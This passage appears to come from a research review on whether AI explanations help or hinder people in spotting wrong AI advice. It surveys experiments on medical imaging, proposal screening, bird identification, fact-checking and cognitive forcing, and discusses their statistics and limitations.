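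Most students still preferred forecasts with data, 78% in the first experiment and 84% in the second. More than half in each experiment also thought these forecasts were more accurate, although the two kinds were equally reliable. Before each decision, students gave forecasts with data higher trust ratings, whether or not the data could reveal a mistake. A designer who asked users which version they preferred would therefore have no reason to suspect that one version was misleading them.

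### Wrong rejections of promising proposals

People may respond differently to a wrong rejection than to a wrong approval, even though the two can count equally in a measure of accuracy. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They had 228 people screen 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. Seventy-two of the screeners counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it.

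The screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough to reach the next round. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with both a recommendation and a written rationale. Lane and colleagues call the rationale a narrative because it is a plausible justification that may not reflect how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. Unlike the experiment on illegal posts, this one directly compares explained and unexplained advice.

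Screeners who received AI advice, with or without a narrative, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those working alone. The narrative made no further difference when GPT-4 recommended approval, or when it recommended rejection on objective grounds, meaning facts that screeners could check. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often with a narrative than without one. Experts were affected about as much as everyone else.

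This difference may arise because people can verify some explanations more easily than others. Someone who reads that a proposal lacks required information can look for that information, but someone who reads in the narrative that the idea is unoriginal has nothing comparable to look up, and a fluent argument may be enough to convince them.

Mouse-click records are consistent with this reading. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a narrative. A specific claim may have given them something to check, but screeners who already disagreed with the advice may also have clicked around to find support for their view.

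### Did the narratives make decisions worse?

In a conference version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues analysed 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it. Screeners who saw narratives followed the AI's recommendations more often than those who saw recommendations alone, but their decisions were no better. The harm from following more wrong advice must therefore have roughly cancelled out the benefit from following more correct advice.

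Press accounts of a newer version describe a worse result. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but adding narratives removed that benefit. Narratives made screeners particularly likely to follow advice to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejected proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers conclude that people relied on the narratives instead of checking for themselves.

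The versions differ on whether screeners with narratives did better than screeners with no AI, but in each version narratives were no better than bare recommendations. The press accounts don't give the number of additional wrong rejections, so the size of the harm is unclear.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newer version, reports that narratives also reduced false positives, the weak proposals that screeners let through. A screener can let a weak proposal through by following a wrong recommendation to approve it or by overruling a correct recommendation to reject it. Narratives didn't change how often people followed approval advice in the earlier analysis, so the improvement probably came from fewer people overruling correct rejections rather than from fewer following wrong approvals.

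The same summary reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time, both with and without narratives. Screeners working alone, who never saw its recommendations, matched them 54% of the time. A manager who tracked only the agreement rate would see almost no effect from the narratives, because their effect was concentrated on certain rejections.

The researchers attribute the pattern partly to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad news more heavily than good. Rejecting a proposal can also feel safer, since it commits no money. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) adds that evaluators tend to distrust novel ideas even when they say they want creative ones. A well-written case against an unusual proposal would give them a way to justify acting on that distrust. The conference version mentions signs that narratives led people to reject more unconventional proposals with high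 potential, but describes the evidence as only suggestive.

Organisations may also find it hard to learn from wrong rejections. A funder usually finds out if a project it backed was bad, but may never find out that one it turned down was good. People who screen proposals therefore seldom learn the right answer, whereas participants in the vehicle and snowfall tasks learned it after every decision and could notice when the display had misled them.

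Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible role for narratives in fraud detection and quality control, where the same bias might be useful because missing a problem can be worse than investigating a harmless case. That would be a reason to use narratives to make people more cautious, but it wouldn't show that they help people judge the advice.

All of these results depend on treating a panel of four experts as correct, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. A "wrong" rejection in this experiment is a disagreement with the panel, which is weaker evidence of a mistake than an undetected tumour or 6 inches of snow.

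### Misses, false alarms and untested comparisons

The Nottingham mammography experiment showed that misses and false alarms can affect people very differently. But that experiment and the aneurysm experiment compared people with and without AI, so neither shows whether an explanation would have reduced the harm.

Explanations may help less with misses than with false alarms. When an aid marks a region, its explanation can describe what looks suspicious there, and a radiologist can examine that spot and disagree. If the aid marks nothing, the radiologist sees no explanation and has no particular place to look. The aid could list the regions it considered and dismissed, but someone would have to read that list for every normal scan.

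The snowfall task avoids this problem because the program always predicts an amount and the display always contains the same icons. It also includes both misses, such as a forecast of 4 inches before a 6-inch snowfall, and false alarms, such as a forecast of 6 inches before a 4-inch snowfall. But Short did not analyse them separately, and the design would make that difficult. For the program that was right 90% of the time, the only error without data was a false alarm and the only error with data was a miss, so any difference between them could come from the type of error or from the presence of data.

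Of the four differences in the table at the start of this section, only the one between wrong rejections and wrong approvals seems to have been tested within a single experiment that included both explained and unexplained advice. But the published results mostly cover how often people followed advice to reject or approve, with less detail on how often they followed it when it was wrong.

Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for plausible and absurd errors. Sekwenz and colleagues could have done so by adding a group that saw a highlighted provision with no rationale. If that group had also chosen the right law for only about a quarter of near misses, the rationale would have made no difference, and the recommendation itself would have caused people's mistakes.

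A comparison between misses and false alarms is also missing. Short's evidence on errors that data can expose or hide comes from separate experiments with different students. One snowfall experiment could address both gaps. It would randomly assign students to see no data, data that agree with the wrong forecasts, or data that expose them. Every group would get the same forecasts, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

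## Experiments that vary whether the explanation is right

The snowfall experiments varied whether the weather data agreed with a wrong forecast. Explanations can also contain mistakes, whether or not the advice is wrong. An AI could correctly diagnose pneumonia but highlight the wrong part of the chest, or accurately describe a shadow on the lung but mistake it for pneumonia.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) name each of the four combinations. The table shows how someone would respond if they judged the advice by its explanation.

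| | Sound explanation | Faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing: accepts the advice | Confusing: notices the fault and may reject good advice |
| Wrong advice | Misleading: finds no fault and accepts the error | Revealing: notices the fault and looks again |

On error cases, this person would do better than with an unexplained aid when the explanation is faulty, and worse when it is sound.

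An explanation can count as sound even when the advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation sound if it describes the X-ray accurately. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied bird identification and counted an explanation as sound if it fitted the species the AI named, even if that species was wrong. Neither definition requires the explanation to show how the AI reached its answer.

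### Two experiments with all four combinations

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person read 80 X-rays. An AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether that finding was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

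Three radiologists had already judged whether each suggestion was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7. When the suggestion was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation identified features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. The researchers averaged the ratings and split the explanations at the median, so "sound" and "faulty" here mean rated better or worse than the typical explanation in the study.

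In the bird experiment, 136 people identified 12 birds, three for each combination. They first named each bird without the AI's help, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and chose again. For about half, the explanation was a written description of features such as a yellow belly and a grey head. The others saw the three training photographs that the AI's image analysis rated most similar to the bird. These photographs counted as sound if all three showed the species the AI had named, and as faulty if at least two showed other species.

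### When a sound explanation hides an error

In the X-ray experiment, written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong but the text was comparatively accurate. Participants then agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than they did without an explanation. Averaged over all the X-rays, including those where the AI was right, the four kinds of display did not differ reliably.

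Kayser and colleagues sorted the explanations their model had produced, rather than writing a good and a bad explanation for the same X-ray. A wrong diagnosis of pneumonia probably gets a better explanation when the X-ray looks a bit like pneumonia. To deal with this, they compared cases where the explanation was shown with cases where it was withheld but had a similar rating. This should remove much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Some of their results were also no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

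In the bird experiment, wrong advice misled experts more often when the photographs were sound. When an expert had named the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time if the photographs were faulty and 29% of the time if they were sound. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the statistical results and the discussion both support this direction.) Three photographs of the same species look like good evidence, even when the bird being identified belongs to a different species.

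Everyone in this experiment saw some explanation, so the 28-point difference isn't a protective effect. Sound photographs may have misled the experts, faulty ones may have made them suspicious, or both. The non-experts showed no such difference, but they had identified only about 6% to 8% of the birds by themselves, so they had very few right answers to give up.

### Arguments for wrong answers

An explanation can highlight accurate text and still support a wrong answer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, give an example from their experiment on questions about short passages. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" and highlighted words around "posthumously declared". The passage says he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, but the title was Khagan. Someone who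 checked only the highlighted words could easily accept the AI's answer.

The 136 participants each judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw highlights from either the AI or other people. Others saw written explanations from people or ChatGPT, and two groups saw no explanation. Explanations of wrong answers always supported those answers, and the experiment did not include faulty explanations of right answers.

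Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which helpful explanations of wrong answers lower performance. Their evidence is indirect. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations judged fewer answers correctly. People also performed best with the highlights rated least helpful. But performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation, and some groups had only about 15 people.

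The correlation with trust may have other causes. Participants rated their trust after all eight questions, so those who had noticed more mistakes had good reason to trust the AI less. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so being suspicious of it was more useful than usual.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested arguments for wrong answers more directly, using science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most participants to solve. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers from a language model. One group saw a "reasoning trace", the text the model generated before answering. The rejection rates in the table are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

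| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides had a protective effect of about 6 points. Unlike the experiment on illegal posts, this one included people who saw the answer without any argument, so it gives some direct support for showing both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance.

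Reasoning traces led to the same overall accuracy as arguments for and against the answer (60.4%). d′, which measures people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, works out at roughly 0.55 for both, compared with about 0.2 for the bare answer. The reasoning traces helped people accept right answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the d′ figures don't fully support this.

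### When a faulty explanation gives the error away

People can take a faulty explanation as a warning only if they recognise the fault. The photographs in the bird experiment had no species names, so participants had to know enough about birds to see that they didn't match. This may be why faulty explanations seemed to help experts.

Besides raising suspicion, some of the faulty photographs practically gave the experts the right answer. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. An explanation that merely looked odd might have protected the experts less.

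Heatmaps also seem to have helped participants notice errors in the X-ray experiment. When participants correctly disagreed with the AI, the lower the radiologists had rated its heatmap, the more useful participants found it. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest is a fairly clear sign that something has gone wrong. Written explanations did not show this pattern. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heatmaps alone.

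When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points more accurate with text and a heatmap than with text alone, perhaps because they could compare the location given in the text with the highlighted area. Across the convincing and revealing cells together, participants were also more accurate with the combination than with no explanation, by 4.3 points in one passage of the paper and 6.3 in another. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but most of the AI's advice was right, so the pooled figure doesn't show how many more errors people caught.

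Participants did not spend longer on X-rays with faulty explanations, which suggests that the faults did not prompt them to re-examine the case. They may instead have rejected the AI's advice simply because the explanation was faulty. Participants also had to rate how useful each explanation was, which probably made them read more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

The people in the X-ray study ranked text explanations highest, although text protected them least. They estimated that the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same image classifier produced the suggestions for both. They also agreed with the AI more often with text alone (67.3%) than with the other displays (63.8% on average).

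*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar lean towards agreement, although it did not vary the quality of the explanations. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Faulty explanations of right advice

In the bird experiment, non-experts who had first misidentified a bird switched to the AI's right answer 26 percentage points more often when the photographs used as an explanation were correct than when they were faulty. The difference for experts who had also been wrong at first was 16 points, but it could have been due to chance (p = .10).

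Written descriptions again made less difference. Morrison and colleagues also added words such as "definitely" to some explanations and "might be" to others, but this change in tone had no reliable effect on whether people followed the advice.

The X-ray results suggest that people overlook faults in text explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Accepting text too readily therefore helped them in these cases, although it hurt them when the advice was wrong.

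In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked whether faulty explanations also do harm once people no longer have the AI's help. They had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The advice was always right, but one group received explanations that did not match the style the AI had named. After 12 buildings, everyone classified six more without help and described each style in writing. A language model graded the descriptions.

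| Group (40 people each) | Correct during the main task | Correct afterwards, without AI | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people with wrong explanations scored 6.5 points lower than those with right ones, a statistically reliable difference. They followed the right advice less often, as the confusing cell predicts. But they scored about 2 points lower than people who saw no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

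Afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations scored about 9 points lower than people who had seen right ones, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .085). Wrong explanations may therefore have reduced how much people learned, but those who saw them still scored 12 points higher than people who had never had AI help.

The descriptions give clearer evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen advice alone (p = .046). They had often learned to give the right label for the wrong reason. This could make them worse at spotting a later mistake by the AI, because they would judge its advice against false ideas of what each style looks like. Spitzer and colleagues never gave them wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether this happens.

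### Explanations that are partly wrong

Real explanations are often partly right, so comparing only right and wrong explanations may exaggerate the harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested how well people learn an AI's rule from more or less correct explanations. Its 200 participants also had to predict how the AI would classify curves. They saw a heatmap of the region that supposedly determined each decision, and the degree of overlap with the true region differed across four groups. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

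| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless, and making it less correct changed little. At least for explanations of this kind, a blatantly wrong one may harm understanding no more than a moderately wrong one. The effect of a small mistake is unclear, because the difference between heatmaps that were 100% and 85% correct could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 15 points.

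Participants also varied widely around these averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% heatmap correctness, nobody predicted more than 75% correctly.

Many people did not realise how little they had understood. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of participants given fully correct heatmaps. A moderate fault can apparently spoil an explanation without being obvious enough to make people wary. Such an explanation might offer none of the protection found in the revealing cell.

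That last step is an inference, because the simulated AI was always right and participants never had to decide whether to follow its advice. Every participant also saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or were just uninformative.

### Explanations produced after the answer

An explanation can expose a fault in the AI's reasoning only if it reflects that reasoning. Many of the explanations in these experiments could not have done this. In the question-answering study, Pafla and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to explain why each answer from a different language model, BERT, was correct, even when the answer was wrong. Palod and colleagues likewise had one model write arguments for another's answers. Such an explanation can expose a mistake only if its argument fits the question badly, and fluent writing can often hide a poor fit.

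Showing people the model's own reasoning trace doesn't necessarily protect them from following wrong advice. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace rejected wrong answers no more often than people who saw the answer alone. The paper also cites evidence that these traces are not always faithful records of the computation behind an answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found, however, that language models' explanations of their own answers help other models, on average, predict what the explaining model will do in related cases. About 7% of explanations from leading models and 15% of those from two small models were highly misleading, meaning that every model using them made the wrong prediction. These tests measure whether explanations help predict an AI's behaviour, not whether they help a person see that its answer is wrong.

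Even a perfectly faithful explanation protects people from only some errors. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia because of a hospital label in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heatmap would highlight the label, and a doctor would see that the diagnosis had no medical basis. If the AI has instead mistaken a harmless shadow for pneumonia, a faithful heatmap would highlight the shadow, and a doctor unsure about it might take the heatmap as confirmation of the diagnosis.

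Making explanations more accurate could therefore reduce protection in some cases. If a developer trained a model to describe X-rays better without making its diagnoses more reliable, doctors would be confused by fewer correct diagnoses, but some explanations whose flaws had helped them spot wrong diagnoses would become misleading.

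## Online experiments comparing explained and unexplained advice

Online experiments can compare explained and unexplained advice across hundreds of people. In most of these experiments, explanations didn't stop people from following wrong advice.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, developed several forms of explanation from principles of cognitive psychology and tested them in two tasks. One was a simulated radiology task, and the other was a new version of Coloured Trails, a research game in which players cross a board of coloured squares by handing in chips of matching colours. The explanations did not reduce overreliance on the AI and sometimes increased it. But with explanations, people finished sooner and often made more accurate decisions overall, without finding the task more demanding.

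The vehicle task produced a similar pattern, with faster decisions and better use of right advice but little protection from wrong advice.

### Two opposite effects in a car-price task

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) suggest that an explanation might help people spot bad advice while also giving them more faith in the AI, which could be why the effect of explanations is often small and changes direction between studies.

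Two hundred online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. For each car, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. For 102 participants, the AI's answer came with a display of how the car's features had contributed to it, while the other 98 saw only the answer. No participants learned whether their answers were right.

The AI was a real model that was 98% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study. The researchers therefore altered some of its input data to cause clear errors, and set its accuracy in the experiment at 50%.

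On average, each participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. Participants therefore ended up with slightly fewer right answers than if they had kept their first ones.

After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how these ratings were related to the number of right answers people gave up. A mediation analysis divides the relationship between two variables into a direct path and paths that run through other variables.

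| Path from perceived transparency to giving up right answers | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 | +0.173 |

The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations. For example, people who rated the AI's transparency one standard deviation higher rated its competence about 0.8 standard deviations higher.

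Among people who considered the AI equally competent and responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible, and both of these went with giving up more right answers. These indirect paths outweigh the direct one, which leaves a small total effect in the harmful direction. The total could be small because transparency has two sizeable effects that mostly cancel out, so it doesn't show that transparency hardly matters.

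These figures describe how transparent people found the AI, not whether they saw an explanation. Explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, so their effect on giving up right answers through perceived transparency is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03, which is close to zero.

The paper's correlations allow a more direct estimate. In the roughly six cases where the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations gave up an average of about 0.3 more right answers than people who didn't. If both groups' first answers were equally good, the protective effect was about −5 percentage points, though this difference could be due to chance.

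### What the mediation analysis can't prove

Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, so the experiment shows that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. But they did not randomly assign trust or responsibility, and the rest of the analysis relies on correlations between people's ratings and their decisions.

Those correlations could arise because the decisions influenced the ratings. Participants gave their ratings after all 12 decisions, and someone who had often switched to the AI's answer had a reason to describe it as competent and responsible. A third factor could also explain the correlations, since people who know little about car prices might both switch more often and trust the AI more. The researchers compared their model with others in which trust and responsibility affected each other, but not with one in which the decisions affected the ratings.

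The evidence for the helpful direct path is particularly fragile. The simple correlation between perceived transparency and giving up right answers is positive, at 0.14. The relationship turns negative only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant, and people's ratings of transparency, trust and responsibility were closely related. The direct path was also barely statistically significant (p = .045), although a second type of regression on the same data gave a similar result.

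Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations do more to persuade people than to correct them, because trust and responsibility predicted harmful changes of answer but not helpful ones. However, perceived transparency had almost the same total effect on helpful changes (0.174) as on harmful ones (0.173). A simpler reading is that people who found the AI transparent changed their answers more often, whether or not the advice was right. In signal detection terms, this would be a shift in bias, with no sign that people were better at telling right advice from wrong.

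A stronger test would directly change how responsible people feel. Matschak and colleagues propose several safeguards, including a reminder that the final decision rests with the user. The dashboard experiment by Kupfer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this would help, since telling people that they were legally responsible for choosing applicants did not make them check more.

### Explanations that should have exposed wrong scores

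In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) used explanations with visible mistakes. They asked 218 people to rate, from 0% to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

Half the participants also saw a bar graph of how five qualifications had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One graph showed an applicant's final grade and English counting heavily or moderately against them, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the graph with the CV could see that there was an error.

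The researchers expected the graphs to make the wrong scores more surprising, but found no sign of this. Participants who saw the graphs gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than participants who didn't. When the scores were accurate, the graphs made little difference.

This result fits poorly with the idea that a faulty explanation helps people notice a wrong answer. The faults were obvious only to someone who went back to the CV, and people may have thought the graph told them enough. Those who saw the graphs rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the other group. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation may have convinced people regardless of its content, as the persuasion account predicts.

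The effect was small, though, and came from an exploratory analysis rather than the planned test. The researchers measured how far people's ratings were from the algorithm's score, not from the correct one. People did not simply copy the algorithm, as their ratings were on average 27 points away from its wrong scores and 15 points away from its accurate ones.

In a set of five experiments on personnel selection, published in 2024, the three that tested explanations found no reliable effect on accuracy. Those three included 791 students, some of whom received no advice. The other two compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a person, without explanations. Across all five, 1,403 students and human-resources employees judged whether applicants met a list of criteria for head of quality management at a car company. Each participant read 16 CVs, and those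 who received advice got correct advice on 12 of them.

In the first of the three experiments, students had 60 seconds per CV, and coloured highlights marked the parts that had supposedly influenced the AI. The highlights did not help students reject wrong advice, and some students complained of time pressure. The second experiment removed the time limit. The highlights then made students more willing to accept right advice, but still did not help them reject wrong advice.

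The third experiment replaced the highlights with a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it and red if not. The bars could make some errors easy to spot, such as when every bar was green but the AI called the applicant unsuitable. But students did not become reliably more accurate. When the advice was wrong, students who saw the bars were more confident in their decisions than those who had no advice. The researchers suggest that the bars may have helped some students spot wrong advice and overrule it confidently, but if so, the benefit was too small to show in their accuracy.

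Across the five experiments, people followed wrong advice in about a tenth of their decisions. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, they followed roughly 40% of the wrong advice. People without advice made the wrong decision about 30% of the time, so the automation-induced loss, meaning the extra errors caused by wrong advice, was probably around 10 percentage points.

### Language models' explanations in claim checking

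People checking a factual claim can compare an AI's explanation with its sources when those sources are available. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with a language model's verdict on each and its certainty as a percentage. The model was wrong on half the claims. Participants could use its verdict or do more research, and everyone could open two documents the model had used as evidence.

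One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. For example, the model rejected a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to the verdict explanation, the claim distorted a quotation, which actually said that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases in the evidence that made the model more or less certain.

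| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Uncertainty explanations seem to have protected people slightly, and verdict explanations seem to have harmed them slightly. Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same experiment and reports no reliable difference between the groups in how often people used wrong verdicts (p = .307). The averages give a d′ of about 1.0 for all three groups, so people were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. At most, the explanations made people a little more or less willing to accept a verdict.

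Explanations made people much less likely to open all the documents, perhaps because the explanations already quoted or summarised the important parts. Reading less did not make people reliably worse at rejecting wrong verdicts. Some participants said they had found mistakes by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence stopped the explanations from misleading people, whereas written reasons appear to have misled people in the innovation-screening study. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the results can't show what would have happened without it. Comparing people who have the evidence with people who don't would test this.

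It is also unclear how the results would carry over to a task in which people must give an answer. Participants who were unsure could choose more research without having to do any, so they could avoid a wrong verdict without knowing the right one. Sun also cautions that a more capable model might write more persuasive explanations of its mistakes, and that selective quotation may be harder to notice in longer documents.

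### How closely people read explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust. They assumed that participants would read the explanations, but found that many did not.

Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from a table of grades and other information, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw which information had most influenced the AI's suggestions, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text.

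In the second round of the study, the researchers tested attention by hiding an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% failed the test. The 283 people in the main analysis had all passed an ordinary attention check if they received one, but they still often made their final choices in only a few seconds.

The 87% figure probably overstates the problem. The instruction appeared with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with every participant's correct first choice, so they had little reason to read on. This fits the timing across all cases, where people spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

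People are most likely to give up a right answer when the AI disagrees with them. They also look more closely in those cases, but this did not reliably protect them. When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

Written explanations held people's attention longest, and final choices took about four times as long as without an explanation, but they also seem to have been the most persuasive. Participants with no previous experience of AI who read them switched to the AI's advice in 77% of cases when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. They apparently followed the text with little regard for whether the advice was good. Participants with AI experience did better with written explanations, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong, but with bar charts they switched to wrong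 advice in 59% of cases.

However, the formats were tested in different rounds, which weakens the comparison between them. In the first round, participants saw highlights or no explanation, and the researchers had chosen the AI's suggestions in advance. In the second, participants saw text or bar charts, and a real model made the suggestions. The AI's mistakes may therefore have been more believable in one round than in the other. The breakdown by AI experience is only descriptive, and some of the percentages must come from quite small numbers of decisions.

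Still, the experiment separates people who don't read an explanation from those who read it and believe it, while a count of wrong answers would combine them. Making explanations more noticeable might help the first group but could leave the second worse off.

### Making people think before they accept the advice

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and Malaya tried to change how people use explanations. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt doctors' snap judgements.

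Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and what to use instead, and estimated how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. It was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Participants could notice this omission, much like the missing rain symbol in the vehicle task, because they could see a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

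Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, ask for it if they wanted it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Result | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
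| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the automation-induced loss from 41 percentage points to 22, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people working alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. In those cases, the overall figures imply that people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when the advice appeared immediately.

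The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show what the explanations contributed. Forcing might work just as well with unexplained advice, by making people form their own opinion.

It also does not show that deciding first is the best form of forcing, since the three designs did not differ reliably. In the car-price and student-dropout experiments, people also decided first but still gave up many right answers. In the dropout experiment, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Spending longer on the first choice could therefore protect right answers but also make people keep wrong ones.

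Participants seemed to like the forcing designs slightly less than the immediate ones. Asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated the immediate designs 3.8 out of 5 on average and the forcing designs 3.6, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and Malaya found that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, but this may partly be because people who noticed the AI's mistakes liked the design less.

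The researchers were concerned that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. It did mainly help those people when the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, people low in the trait improved from 9% to 26% at finding the ingredient to remove, almost as much as people high in it, who improved from 8% to 29%.

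### Do online experiments make people careless?

A possible objection to all these results is that the experiments themselves cause the inattention. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list earlier studies that found overreliance, which gave participants 20 to 50 tasks in a row. People who tire of a task may start agreeing with the AI to get through it.

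Zhang and colleagues asked 47 people to identify professions from 50 short biographies, with predictions from an AI. The AI got one prediction wrong in each block of five biographies. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart. About half of all participants saw highlights that explained the predictions.

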